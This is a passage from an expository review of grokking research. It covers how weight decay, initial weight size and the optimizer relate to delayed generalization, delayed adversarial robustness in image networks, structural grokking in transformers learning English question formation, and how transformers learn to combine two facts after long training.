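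1. At first, weight decay shrinks the weights but hardly changes their direction. They stay close to αe^(−λt) times the initial pattern.
2. The network multiplies the effect of any change in direction by (αe^(−λt))^L. While this number is large, tiny changes of direction are enough to fit the training data, so training stays lazy.
3. At about t = (ln α)/λ, the multiplier has dropped to about 1. Tiny changes no longer suffice, and the weights turn toward a solution that gives the right answers the largest possible lead for a given norm.

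The delay depends on the initial size and on weight decay as it does in *Omnigrok*, but without a special range of norms. Weight decay makes the change sharp. When Lyu and colleagues removed it in a modular addition experiment, the network still generalized perfectly in the end, but gradually. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) also treats weight decay as triggering or speeding up the change from lazy to rich training.

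The later solution isn't always better. Lyu and colleagues constructed a dataset on which the early, lazy solution generalized and the later one overfitted. Test accuracy reached 100% early and then suddenly dropped, which they call "misgrokking". Whether weight decay favors a solution that generalizes depends on the task.

### Could the optimizer be responsible?

Large weights may slow a network down for a simpler reason. Adam, the optimizer used in most of these experiments, takes steps of roughly the same size however large the weights are. With a step of 0.001, a weight of 1 changes by 0.1%, but a weight of 9 changes by only about 0.01%. A commenter raised this objection to *Omnigrok* in the online discussion of the circuit-efficiency paper by Varma and colleagues. One of that paper's authors asked why this would slow the general solution more than memorization. The commenter suggested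 that both might normally be too fast for anyone to notice the difference, and the author had no better explanation.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, studied delayed generalization on addition modulo 117. For Adam, they define the effective learning rate as the learning rate divided by the parameter norm. They let the norm change freely in some networks and regularly rescaled others to their initial norm. The rescaled networks generalized quickly and consistently, while the others needed strong weight decay to do so. A falling norm was therefore unnecessary as long as the effective learning rate stayed high. In another experiment, they trained a network for several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for it to generalize. It generalized soon after they raised the rate.

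The objection is at least partly right, but relative step size cannot fully explain the delay. Kumar and colleagues found a delay using plain gradient descent instead of Adam. In the experiments of Truong, Doan and colleagues, a 10% higher norm made each step only about 9% smaller relative to the weights but doubled the delay. Lyle and colleagues also found that rescaled networks with LayerNorm did not generalize at all until the researchers applied weight decay to LayerNorm's own scaling parameters. All of these tests used arithmetic or artificial data, so it remains unclear how much Adam contributed to the delay on digits.

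### Delayed robustness in image networks

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) make a much broader claim. They trained image networks with standard initial weights, in most cases without weight decay, and tested them on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network answer wrongly. After each training step, they made these examples by repeatedly adjusting the pixels of the test images in the direction that raises the loss, within a fixed limit.

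Humayun and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a common 18-layer network, on small color photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset. The network began to resist the altered images after about 10,000 steps, and by step 200,000 it did almost as well on them as on ordinary test images. The researchers found similar delays with digits, two other sets of photographs and a small text model. They call the pattern delayed robustness.

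The late rise in performance on adversarially altered images doesn't meet the strict definition of delayed generalization. The network has fitted its training data, and further training on the same data does help, but the network already performs well on unseen cases of the same task. The altered images are an out-of-distribution test. They also change during training, because each attack targets the network's current weights, so the late rise doesn't measure progress on a fixed set of images.

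A second concern is whether the robustness is real. An attack that follows the gradient can fail because the gradient is too small to be useful, and rounding errors like those described by Prieto and colleagues might shrink it in this way. But *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found the same late rise in robustness on digits with AutoAttack, which combines several kinds of attack, so a failed attack is a less likely explanation.

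The networks also lacked batch normalization, a component of a standard ResNet that rescales the network's signals using averages over a batch of examples. When Humayun and colleagues put it back, delayed robustness disappeared or came much later, which is hard to reconcile with the word "always" in their title.

Humayun and colleagues explain this by the shape of the function that the network computes. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and apply a different linear formula in each. Late in training, the borders between regions move away from the training examples and gather where the network switches from one answer to another. Small changes to an image are then less likely to change the answer. They say they do not know why the borders move so late.

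Weight decay has no consistent effect here. On digits, raising it from 0 to 1 delayed the robustness, and on CIFAR10 it could speed up or slow down the movement of the borders, depending on its strength. A follow-up, *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and Balestriero, 2025), used a different penalty, on how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. This brought on the late improvements much sooner than weight decay did. These results give little support to the idea that weight decay drives delayed robustness by favoring small-norm solutions.

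### What the setup contributes

The delay in ordinary test performance on digits and molecules results from the setup. It appeared with enlarged initial weights and small training sets, and it was absent with standard weights in *Omnigrok*'s comparisons. The results on film reviews suggest the same explanation, but less clearly. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) goes further and interprets grokking in general as "a special case of a poorly initialized setup in the lazy regime".

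Several recent studies also had to create the delay on purpose. Sakamoto and Sato enlarged the initial weights. Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used a penalty that steers networks away from flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The penalty delayed generalization even on datasets where it is not normally delayed. In *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), a network trained on simulated magnetic materials showed no delay with default initial weights and no weight decay. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) produced delays without large initial weights, using penalties that favor weights with many zeros or with a simple low-rank structure.

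A more natural explanation seems to be that a network can fit its training data at one speed and improve its features at another. Sakamoto and Sato prove a version of this for networks trained with weight decay. The time needed to fit the data does not depend on the weight decay strength λ, but the time needed for each class's representations to cluster tightly is proportional to 1/λ. In their experiments on digits, this clustering happened as test accuracy rose. But it may only accompany generalization, because networks generalized equally well when Han and colleagues prevented the clustering.

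Ordinary training can also make a network's weights too large for easy feature learning, even if no one enlarges them before training. Lyle and colleagues trained image networks on part of CIFAR10 for 70 epochs, then on all of it for another 70. Networks trained this way often end up less accurate than networks that have all the images from the start, partly because their weights grow during the first stage, so later steps change the features less. The disadvantage disappeared when Lyle and colleagues held down the norm of the weights and raised the learning rate again for the second stage. This is not delayed generalization, because the networks received new data.

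## Do transformers learn sentence structure long after they fit the training sentences?

Transformers learning grammar show a different kind of delay. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues trained small transformers on three tasks, including turning statements into questions. The networks soon handled new sentences of the kinds they had practiced on, but they began to handle sentences with a new structure only after much more training. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking.

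### Two rules for forming a question

English forms many questions by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "does", to the front of the sentence. A learner could follow a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The hierarchical rule depends on how the words group into phrases.

| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
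|---|---|---|
| Your dog does chase the cats that do sleep. | Does your dog chase the cats that do sleep? | Does your dog chase the cats that do sleep? |
| Your dog that doesn't bark does sleep. | Doesn't your dog that bark does sleep? | Does your dog that doesn't bark sleep? |

The two rules give the same result for the first statement. In the second, the linear rule moves the wrong auxiliary because "that doesn't bark" is part of the subject.

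Linguists have long argued over this example. Children follow the hierarchical rule even though they probably hear very few sentences that rule out the linear one. Noam Chomsky concluded from this that people are born with a bias toward hierarchical grammar. To look for a similar bias in neural networks, Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen generated artificial sentences with a small vocabulary. In half of the 100,000 training examples, the network has to turn a statement into a question, and both rules always give the same answer. In the other half, it has to copy a statement unchanged, and some of these statements have the same structure as the second one in the table. The network therefore sees this structure in training but never has to turn it into a question.

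The in-distribution test uses new statements on which the rules agree, and the out-of-distribution test uses only statements on which they differ. Researchers usually check just the first word of the question. A network that follows either rule gets 100% on the in-distribution test. On the out-of-distribution test, it gets 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear rule. Choosing at random between the two auxiliaries would give 50%.

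### The late rise

In Murty and colleagues' second task, the model had to put past-tense sentences into the present. In "The dog near the cats barked", the verb becomes "barks" if it agrees with its subject, "dog", and "bark" if it agrees with the nearest noun, "cats". The third task used strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket has to match the right opening one.

Murty and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers and repeated each run with ten random seeds. Training lasted 300,000 to 400,000 steps, although the training loss was flat from about step 10,000. They compared each network at the end of training with the same network at the point of early stopping, when performance on familiar kinds of sentence had stopped improving. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) put first-word accuracy on the new questions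 at roughly 34% without the extra training and 92% with it.

Two other teams reproduced the delay. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) reports it on five tasks, and *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) reports it on the original question data. In the second study, once the training loss had converged, every run's accuracy on the new structure fell to 0%, and all the networks were following the linear rule.

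In experiments by Murty and colleagues, networks of middle depth did better than very shallow or very deep ones. Later teams used six layers for questions and four for tense. The six-layer network has about 18 million parameters, or 180 per training example, which gives it ample capacity to memorize the data. Extra capacity did not help, but nobody has explained why, and a ten-layer network is still tiny by the standards of current language models.

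The delay is between success on familiar sentence structures and success on new ones, not between success on training data and success on test data. Ahuja and colleagues used eight examples per step, so 300,000 steps were only 24 passes through the data. By about step 6,000, the network already contained a mechanism that scored 100% on unseen sentences with familiar structures. The network had trained on fewer than half of the examples by then, so the mechanism cannot have reached this score by memorizing the training set.

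By the strict definition, structural grokking is not delayed generalization, because the network never spends a long time failing on unseen examples of the kind it trains on. It moves from one general rule to another, and only the out-of-distribution test shows which rule it is using. Qin and colleagues draw the same distinction.

First-word accuracy can also overstate a network's ability, because a network can learn which auxiliary to move without being able to write the rest of the question. DuSell and Cotterell trained ordinary transformers with about 200,000 parameters until performance on familiar sentences stopped improving. On the new structure, these networks gave the correct first word an average probability of about 65%, but gave the complete correct question only 0.5%.

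### Tree structure and parameter norm

To find out what changes inside the networks, Murty and colleagues used a score for how tree-like a transformer's computation is. The idea is that in a tree, the meaning of a phrase is built from the words inside it. The score takes three steps:

1. Compute the network's representation of a phrase twice, once with the whole sentence available and once with the phrase cut off from the other words. If the two are similar, the network builds the phrase mostly from its own words.
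2. Search for the way of dividing the sentence into nested phrases that makes these differences smallest overall.
3. Compare this best tree with random trees. The larger its advantage, the higher the score.

A tree-like network would represent "your dog that doesn't bark" in nearly the same way whether or not "does sleep" followed it.

This score identified the depths at which networks generalized best, but the parameter norm did not. The norm grew throughout training in all the networks, whether or not they learned the hierarchical rule, whereas in modular addition with weight decay it fell.

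Murty and colleagues trained with the AdamW optimizer but don't report how much weight decay they used. The default in the software library PyTorch is 0.01. With the learning rate of 0.0001 that later teams took from the paper, this default would shrink an unused weight by at most about a quarter over 300,000 steps. Ahuja and colleagues and Qin and colleagues used Adam, which has no weight decay by default, and still saw the late rise. DuSell and Cotterell found that adding weight decay generally weakened hierarchical generalization, although they stopped training too early to test its effect on a late rise.

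None of this supports the idea that weight decay drives the change. But a growing norm does not rule out circuit efficiency, because the logits may have grown as well. A direct test would scale the linear and hierarchical mechanisms to the same logits and compare their norms, but none of these studies reports such a test.

A deeper problem with applying the theory here is that its main argument concerns memorization, which needs more norm as the training set grows, and the linear rule is not memorization. The linear rule answers every training question correctly, so it needs no extra norm when more questions of the same kind are added. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a critical dataset size, or that the hierarchical rule needs less norm. Any advantage of the hierarchical rule has to come from something else the network learns to predict.

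### Predicting every word

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from the training objective, which determines which words count toward the loss. In language modeling, the network predicts every word, including those of the original statement. In sequence-to-sequence training, it reads the statement, and the loss covers only the question. They also tried three other objectives, including one in which the network chooses the right auxiliary from a list of four.

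They compared the objectives on English and German questions, passive sentences, verb tense, and a simpler task of choosing "swim" or "swims" to match the subject. Nearly all the networks scored close to 100% on familiar structures. On new structures, only the networks trained with language modeling did well on all five tasks, though they averaged about 75% on English questions and on tense, with some of the five seeds reaching 100% and others doing worse. The difference between objectives probably explains why earlier researchers, who used sequence-to-sequence training, concluded that transformers follow the linear rule.

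Sequence-to-sequence training also seemed to work on the tense task, but this result may be misleading. The main verb's subject is always the first noun in that dataset, so a network could succeed by making the verb agree with the first noun, without learning how words group into phrases. The tree-structuredness score of these networks stayed low throughout training, while the score of the language-modeling networks rose.

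To explain why predicting every word would favor the hierarchical rule, Ahuja and colleagues compared grammars that could have generated the training sentences. They gave each grammar a total score:

log P(grammar) + log P(sentences | grammar)

The first term measures simplicity and is higher for grammars with fewer and shorter rules. The second measures how well the grammar fits the data. They calculated both for the task of matching verb to subject, using one dataset with 12 sentence patterns and another with 120. A pattern is a sequence of word classes, such as article, singular noun, verb. Scores closer to zero are better:

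| Grammar | Simplicity, 12 patterns | Total, 12 patterns | Simplicity, 120 patterns | Total, 120 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −169 | −203 | −367 | −1,006 |
| Linear | −190 | −220 | −619 | −1,235 |
| List of memorized patterns | −281 | −311 | −4,567 | −5,141 |
| Any word class can follow any other | −51 | −172 | −58 | −2,355 |

With 120 patterns, the hierarchical grammar has the best total, and transformers trained on these data followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. With 12 patterns, the grammar with hardly any rules has the best total, and transformers trained on those data got about 50% of the verbs right, so they favored neither rule.

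The calculation resembles the argument for circuit efficiency, but uses grammar length in place of parameter norm. Going from 12 to 120 patterns makes the memorized list far more complicated, while the hierarchical grammar grows only moderately. The linear grammar also grows faster than the hierarchical one, because it needs separate rules for each combination of nouns and verbs. So the linear rule may be short when it only has to choose one auxiliary, but long when it has to predict whole sentences.

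This is only a correlation, from two datasets on one task, and nobody has shown that a transformer can implement a simpler grammar with a smaller norm. As Qin and colleagues point out, the correlation also doesn't explain why models learn the hierarchical rule late or why runs with some seeds never learn it. Ahuja and colleagues agree that the reason for the delay is unclear.

### Both rules in one network

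Ahuja and colleagues also looked for the two rules inside a single network. They switched off some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words, without changing any weights. To find the hierarchical rule, they used 100 examples of the new structure to choose which heads to keep. To find the linear rule, they kept heads that did well on the training data but badly on those examples.

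At step 15,000, the full network chose the right auxiliary for 30% of the new sentences. One subset of its attention heads scored 100% on those sentences, while another scored 0% on them but got all the familiar sentences right. The linear mechanism first appeared at about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one at about step 9,000, when the full network scored only 5% on the new sentences.

Choosing heads with the help of the new sentences appears to reveal the hierarchical rule rather than create it. The same procedure failed to find this rule in untrained networks and in networks whose training data included examples that fit only the linear rule. When the researchers instead added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could find no linear mechanism.

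As in modular addition, the later rule is present well before the test score reflects it. But here it forms only about 3,000 steps after the earlier rule, so the time it takes to form can explain little of the delay. Most of the delay is the time before the full network uses it. The linear mechanism also remains until the end of training, unlike most of the memorized answers in modular addition.

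### The data mix and the random seed

Qin and colleagues show that the copied statements largely determine which rule the model learns. They distinguish center-embedded sentences, where a clause comes between the subject and its verb ("Your dog that doesn't bark does sleep"), from right-branching sentences, where the extra clause comes at the end ("Your dog does chase the cats that do sleep"). Nearby words predict the verb well in right-branching sentences, but in center-embedded ones the subject can be several words away from its verb.

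They kept all the question examples, changed only the copied statements, and trained networks with 50 seeds on each version. No network learned the hierarchical rule when the copied statements were all right-branching or were left out. The networks strongly favored that rule when the statements were all center-embedded. Accuracy on familiar questions was 100% in every case. Ahuja and colleagues also found that removing the copying task greatly reduced accuracy on new questions, but it made little difference on the tense task.

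Small changes in the mix of copied statements had large effects. Making 1% of them right-branching made networks much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. With 99% right-branching and 1% center-embedded statements, networks consistently learned the linear rule. Without that 1%, they learned neither rule, and their accuracy on new questions was close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four auxiliaries.

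With mixed data, the outcome also depended on the random seed. Runs that settled on a rule ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy on the new structure. In other runs, accuracy on the new structure fluctuated for much of training, even though performance on familiar sentences was steady. An average of 75% can therefore combine networks that always follow the hierarchical rule with networks that follow neither rule consistently. For an unstable run, the final score also depends on when training stops.

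The variety of sentences matters too. Qin and colleagues kept the number of center-embedded statements at 50,000 but changed how many distinct grammatical structures they contained:

- With fewer than 5 structures, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had seen.
- With 5 to 20 structures, many runs were unstable.
- With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

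This is closer to the critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues, since it concerns when a model uses a rule instead of memorized patterns. But the number of examples never changed here, so the relevant quantity is the variety of the data.

Qin and colleagues conclude that structural grokking results from a conflict within the training data. The original dataset contains both kinds of copied statement, which favor different rules, and the network takes a long time to settle on one. When nearly all the statements favor one rule, the network learns it without a gradual transition. If this explanation is right, long training helps only when the data already contain enough evidence for the hierarchical rule, and even then training fails with some random seeds.

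### Other routes to the hierarchical rule

Networks can also learn the hierarchical rule without such long training. DuSell and Cotterell added a stack to transformers. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits nested phrases. The best version assigned the complete correct question a probability of 32% on average, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary transformer. Neither model was trained past convergence.

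Ordinary text provides many indirect clues to sentence structure. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) removed the sentences that directly support the hierarchical rule from its training text. Transformers trained on 10 million words still scored above chance across a range of grammatical tests. But on some questions with a relative clause, accuracy was close to chance even after 100 million words.

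A network's knowledge of sentence structure may also be tied to particular words. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained language models on one language and then on English text without sentences that distinguish the two rules for matching verbs to subjects. Some models had seen such sentences in their first language and others had not. On a test where guessing gives 50%, seeing them raised accuracy from 56.0% to 61.5% when the first language was also English, from 52.8% to 54.5% when it was German, and from 51.2% to 51.8% when it was Japanese. When the two stages used completely separate vocabularies, the benefit did not carry over even from English to English.

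## How do transformers learn to combine two facts through long training?

Someone who knows that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and that Warsaw is in Poland can work out which country she was born in. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers to combine pairs of invented facts in this way. The networks first memorized the combinations in their training data and could work out new ones only after much more training. Unlike the late rise in the grammar experiments, this meets the strict definition of delayed generalization. Wang and colleagues explain the delay by circuit efficiency, so their experiments also show how well that theory applies to stored knowledge.

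The network has to answer without writing down the intermediate step, a skill researchers call implicit reasoning. At the time, large language models could often recall two facts but failed to combine them, and this gap was no smaller in larger models. The experiments tested whether transformers can learn this skill at all.

### The task

The facts describe a random world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, and each of these leads to a randomly chosen entity. This gives 40,000 atomic facts. An inferred fact follows from two of them:

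(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) → (h, r₁, r₂, t)

In the example above, h is Marie Curie, r₁ is "birthplace", b is Warsaw, r₂ is "country" and t is Poland. The network receives h, r₁ and r₂ and has to answer t without being given b, the "bridge entity" that connects the two facts. Because the world is random, the network cannot guess the answer from similar entities.

The training data contain all 40,000 atomic facts, but only 38,000 of them are used to make inferred facts. The network sees the other 2,000 only on their own. This allows two tests:

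- **In-distribution:** new combinations of the 38,000 facts, each of which also appears in other combinations during training.
- **Out-of-distribution:** combinations of the 2,000 facts that the network has seen only on their own.

The inferred-to-atomic ratio is the number of inferred facts in training divided by 38,000. In the main run it was 7.2, or about 274,000 inferred facts. Each of the 38,000 facts leads to an entity with about 19 usable facts of its own, so roughly 720,000 combinations are possible, and the network trained on 38% of them.

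The network had the standard design of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, but with 8 layers. It was heavily overparameterized, with about 57 million parameters, or 180 for every training example. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated, it could store about 60 times the information needed to memorize every answer.

### The delay

Training accuracy passed 99% on both atomic and inferred facts at around step 14,000. Accuracy on the in-distribution test had not exceeded 9.2% by then, but it kept rising as training continued on the same data. It came close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps as the network had needed to fit the training data. At 512 examples per step, fitting the data took about 23 passes through the training set, and near-perfect generalization took more than 1,100.

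Wang and colleagues extended the network's training to 2 million steps, more than 3,000 passes through the data, and saw no sign of generalization on the out-of-distribution test.

Similar behavior appeared when each entity had a two-part name, like a first name and a surname, instead of a single symbol. The transformers took longer to generalize when more entities shared names, but they always did eventually on the in-distribution test.

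*Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, the conference version of the paper, states in its attached checklist that the runs were not repeated extensively. Early checks suggested that chance had little effect on the results. The broad pattern is probably reliable, but the exact length of the delay is less certain.

### Two ways to look inside

Wang and colleagues examined the network's hidden states to find out what changes during the delay. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a transformer computes at one layer for one position in the input. The input has three positions, for h, r₁ and r₂, and the network gives its answer at the last one. Each state can depend only on its own position and earlier ones, so the state at r₁ can depend on h and r₁ but not on r₂.

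The first method is the logit lens. A transformer normally converts only its final hidden state into logits. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a hidden state from an earlier layer to see which symbol would score highest. If "Warsaw" scores highest at r₁ halfway through the network, the network has probably found the bridge entity by then. The method can miss information that the network holds in another form.

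It also cannot show whether the network uses what it has found. For that, the researchers used causal tracing:

1. Run the network on a normal input, such as "Marie Curie, birthplace, country", and record its hidden states.
2. Run it again with one symbol replaced by another of the same type, chosen so that the answer changes. "Birthplace" might become "place of death", which for Curie was in France.
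3. Repeat the normal run, but swap in one hidden state from the altered run, and check whether the answer changes.

The share of examples in which the answer changes measures how strongly that state affects the answer. A share of 0 means the answer never changes, and 1 means it always does. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used a related method, which added random noise to the input and then restored single states to see how far the right answer recovered. Replacing a symbol instead of adding noise keeps the altered input closer to what the network saw in training.

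### The two-hop circuit

The researchers applied both methods to 300 inferred facts from the training set, at many checkpoints of a run with a ratio of 9. Once the network had generalized, it answered in two stages, or "hops":

1. The lower layers, up to layer 5, look up the first fact. The state at r₁ then holds the bridge entity, while the state at r₂ holds the second relation.
2. The upper layers, from 5 to 8, combine the bridge entity with the second relation and look up the second fact. The result is the answer.

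The logit lens showed the bridge entity at r₁ from the start of the delay. The atomic fact "Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw" already trains the network to answer "Warsaw" at this position, and the relation that follows cannot affect what the network computes there. A network that has learned the atomic facts can therefore do much of the first hop without further training.

At the start of the delay, the network lacked a way to use the result. Swapping the layer-5 state at r₁ hardly ever changed the final answer. Since the answer depends on r₁, the network must already have passed information about r₁ to the last position in an earlier layer. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was most likely recalling a memorized answer for the whole combination of h, r₁ and r₂, without using the bridge entity.

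During the delay, the state at r₁ had a growing effect on the answer, and the second relation became easier to read at the last position. Both changes fit the idea that the upper layers were gradually learning the second hop. The causal effects changed smoothly.

This resembles how the rotation rule gradually forms in modular addition, but the evidence is less complete. Wang and colleagues infer that the memorizing circuit declines from the growing influence of the generalizing circuit, rather than measuring the decline separately.

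The circuit also suggests why the rule might be slow to learn, which the theory of Varma and colleagues leaves mostly unexplained. The upper layers need to have their own copy of the facts and to receive the bridge entity, and neither is much use without the other. This fits Jermyn and Shlegeris's idea, though nobody tested it here.

### Counting the stored facts

Wang and colleagues used the number of facts each circuit has to store as a rough stand-in for the parameter norm that circuit needs, which they did not measure.

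The memorizing circuit stores the 38,000 atomic facts and every inferred fact in the training set, which makes (1 + ratio) × 38,000. The two-hop circuit stores the atomic facts in the lower layers and a second copy in the upper layers, of those that appear as the second fact in some training example. That is at most 2 × 38,000, however many inferred facts there are. (Both circuits also store the remaining 2,000 atomic facts, which make little difference.)

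| Inferred-to-atomic ratio | Facts stored by memorizing | Facts stored by the rule, at most | Memorizing compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 174,800 | 76,000 | 2.3 times |
| 7.2 | 311,600 | 76,000 | 4.1 times |
| 18 | 722,000 | 76,000 | 9.5 times |

Weight decay, and anything else in training that favors efficient circuits, should then move the network from memorizing to using the rule. Wang and colleagues expect this to happen faster when the ratio is higher.

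The count is a plausible stand-in for norm, since a network presumably needs more norm to store more facts. But using it assumes that every fact takes about the same norm to store, whichever circuit stores it, and leaves out the norm needed to pass the bridge entity to the upper layers. The researchers argue that such additional norm becomes negligible as the number of facts grows. The count also cannot be used to predict how long the delay should be at a given ratio.

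### The ratio and the amount of data

Wang and colleagues tried six ratios between 3.6 and 18 with 2,000 entities. Networks generalized faster at higher ratios, matching the first prediction. At 18 the delay nearly vanished, with accuracy on unseen combinations reaching 96.7% before training accuracy had levelled off. At all six ratios, the network fitted its training data within 25,000 steps.

Raising the ratio also adds training data, so this result alone could not show which one mattered. The researchers therefore held the ratio at 9 and trained on worlds with 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 entities. The largest had about 1.9 million training examples, five times as many as the smallest. The gap between the training and test curves, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same, and out-of-distribution accuracy stayed at zero.

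This also follows from the counting argument, because a larger world adds facts to both circuits in the same proportion. Wang and colleagues conclude that critical dataset size is the wrong quantity, and that there may instead be a "critical data distribution", a balance of inferred and atomic facts at which the network's behavior changes.

This is a smaller correction than it seems. In modular addition only memorizing becomes more expensive with more data, but in the two-fact task the rule has to store facts as well. For a fixed set of atomic facts, the same reasoning still gives a critical number of examples. It is the point where

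(1 + ratio) × 38,000 = 2 × 38,000

so the critical ratio is about 1. With 2,000 entities this means 38,000 inferred facts, and with 10,000 entities it means 190,000. The critical size grows with the number of facts to be combined, but the principle is the one Varma and colleagues proposed.

No network was trained near that ratio. The lowest ratio tested was 3.6, where, by this count, memorizing already requires more than twice as much storage as the rule. The experiments therefore show that the ratio affects the speed of generalization, but not that there is a threshold below which networks keep memorizing. They also didn't include a test like the ungrokking experiments on modular addition, where networks went back to memorizing after losing some of their data.

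The ratio could also matter for reasons other than efficiency. Every entity has 20 facts, so raising the ratio from 3.6 to 18 increases the share of all possible combinations that the network has seen from about 19% to 95%. Power and colleagues had found that networks generalize sooner when they train on more of an arithmetic table. A higher ratio also gives more practice at the second hop, because each atomic fact appears as the second fact in more training examples. That might help the network learn the rule sooner even if efficiency played no role. Varying the number of facts per entity could separate the effect of the ratio from that of the share of combinations seen.

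How the researchers measured speed adds a further complication. With five times the data and the same batch size, each pass takes five times as many steps, so a delay that is constant in passes is about five times as long in steps. Under the simplest form of the norm-separation law, the delay would instead stay constant in steps.

### Weight decay and model size

If efficiency drives the change, stronger weight decay should bring it on sooner. Wang and colleagues tested weight decays of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 at a ratio of 9, and the model generalized faster with stronger weight decay.

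Long training also gave weight decay time to shrink unused weights. At the usual setting of 0.1, with a learning rate of 0.0001, an unused weight would lose about 13% of its size in the first 14,000 steps but 99.9% over 700,000 steps. The default weight decay would have had far less effect in the sentence-structure experiments.

This supports a role for weight decay better than the results on images or grammar do. It still doesn't show that weight decay works by favoring the circuit with the smaller norm, because it may instead help in the way Prieto and colleagues describe. The comparison included no network without weight decay, and the researchers did not report the parameter norm during the delay or the norm each circuit needs to produce the same logits.

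Larger networks, with 24 and 36 layers (roughly 300 million and 700 million parameters), behaved in much the same way at ratios of 5.4, 9 and 18 but needed fewer steps. Their extra capacity did not seem to make them rely on memorization for longer.

However, the curves for the larger networks end between 22,500 and 30,000 steps, while the 8-layer network needed hundreds of thousands of steps to generalize fully at a ratio of 7.2. The comparison covers most of the process at a ratio of 18, where generalization is quick, but may cover only the early part at the lower ratios. All of these networks also have far more parameters than they need for a few hundred thousand facts, unlike a language model in pretraining.

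### Why some facts never combine

The two-hop circuit could explain the failure on the out-of-distribution test. Suppose "Warsaw, country, Poland" appeared in training only on its own. The network stores this fact in the lower layers, where it looks up answers to direct questions. The question about Marie Curie requires the same fact in the upper layers, because the network retrieves Warsaw only halfway through its layers. The upper layers have no copy of the fact, because no training example required one there.

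Wang and colleagues found that on these questions, the layer 5 hidden state at r₁ held the right bridge entity and the one at r₂ held the right relation, just as on the in-distribution test. The first hop worked, so the failure had to come from the second hop.

Longer training cannot fix this, because the training loss does not reward storing a second copy of a fact that the network uses only on its own. If anything, weight decay penalizes the extra copy. An efficient circuit therefore need not be fully general. The two-hop circuit works on new combinations of the 38,000 facts but fails on the other 2,000.

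If the explanation is right, the network should do better when its upper and lower layers share stored facts. The researchers tested this by making layers 5 to 8 use the same weights as layers 1 to 4. At a ratio of 12.6, this network began to generalize out of distribution, though much more slowly than it did in distribution. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) extends the idea to transformers that pass their signals through the same layers repeatedly.

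Changing the training data can also help. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the standard architecture but added a copy of every atomic fact with a meaningless placeholder in front. The placeholder moved the fact to the position in the input where the second hop happens. In a smaller world of 200 entities and 20 relations, their network eventually got all the out-of-distribution combinations right. In a world of the original size, it had improved only partly by the end of training.

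When Venuto and Venuto used the placeholder only for the facts that never appeared in combinations, the network did not generalize to them. It did so only when they put the other facts in the same format too, which may have let it process both groups the same way. This result supports the view that the network's difficulty lies in where it can use a fact, and that the transformer architecture itself does not make the task impossible.

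### Comparing two entities

A second task also uses two facts but has a different outcome. Wang and colleagues assigned each of 1,000 entities a random value from 1 to 20 for each of 20 attributes, such as age. The network learned these 20,000 atomic facts and also learned to compare two entities on a given attribute, answering whether the first entity's value is lower than, equal to or higher than the second's.

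The researchers again kept some atomic facts, this time 10%, out of all the training comparisons. Generalization was again delayed, and came sooner at higher ratios. But unlike before, the networks also learned to compare entities using these facts, which they had seen only individually.

This seems to be because the two lookups in a comparison don't depend on each other. A network can look up Anna's and Ben's ages at the same time to determine whether Anna is older, but it has to look up Marie Curie's birthplace before it can look up which country that place is in.

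The circuit the researchers found works in this way:

1. At the position of the attribute, the network prepares the three possible answers, such as "younger", "same age" and "older".
2. The lower layers look up the first entity's value at its position and the second entity's value at its own.
3. The upper layers compare the two values and pick the right answer.

The network needs each fact only in its lower layers, where it also stores facts it has seen only on their own. Once it has learned to compare values, it can therefore use any of these facts. During the delay, the values became easier to read from the hidden states, and the first entity's state had a growing effect on the answer.

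The counting argument gives the rule an even larger advantage on this task, because the rule stores each atomic fact once instead of twice. At a ratio of 7.2, memorizing would require storing about 8.2 times as many facts as the rule does, ignoring the small overhead of the comparison itself.

The two tasks show that late generalization can vary in scope. After long training, both networks replaced memorized answers with a rule and did well on new cases that used familiar facts. How widely the rule applied beyond those cases depended on where the network had to store its facts, so a test that used only familiar facts would have missed the difference.

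### A harder comparison task

Wang and colleagues also made a version of the comparison task that requires many more facts. For each attribute, they withheld the values of about 100 entities. The training data instead included some comparisons between these entities and others whose values the network did learn. They then tested the network on comparisons between two entities with withheld values.

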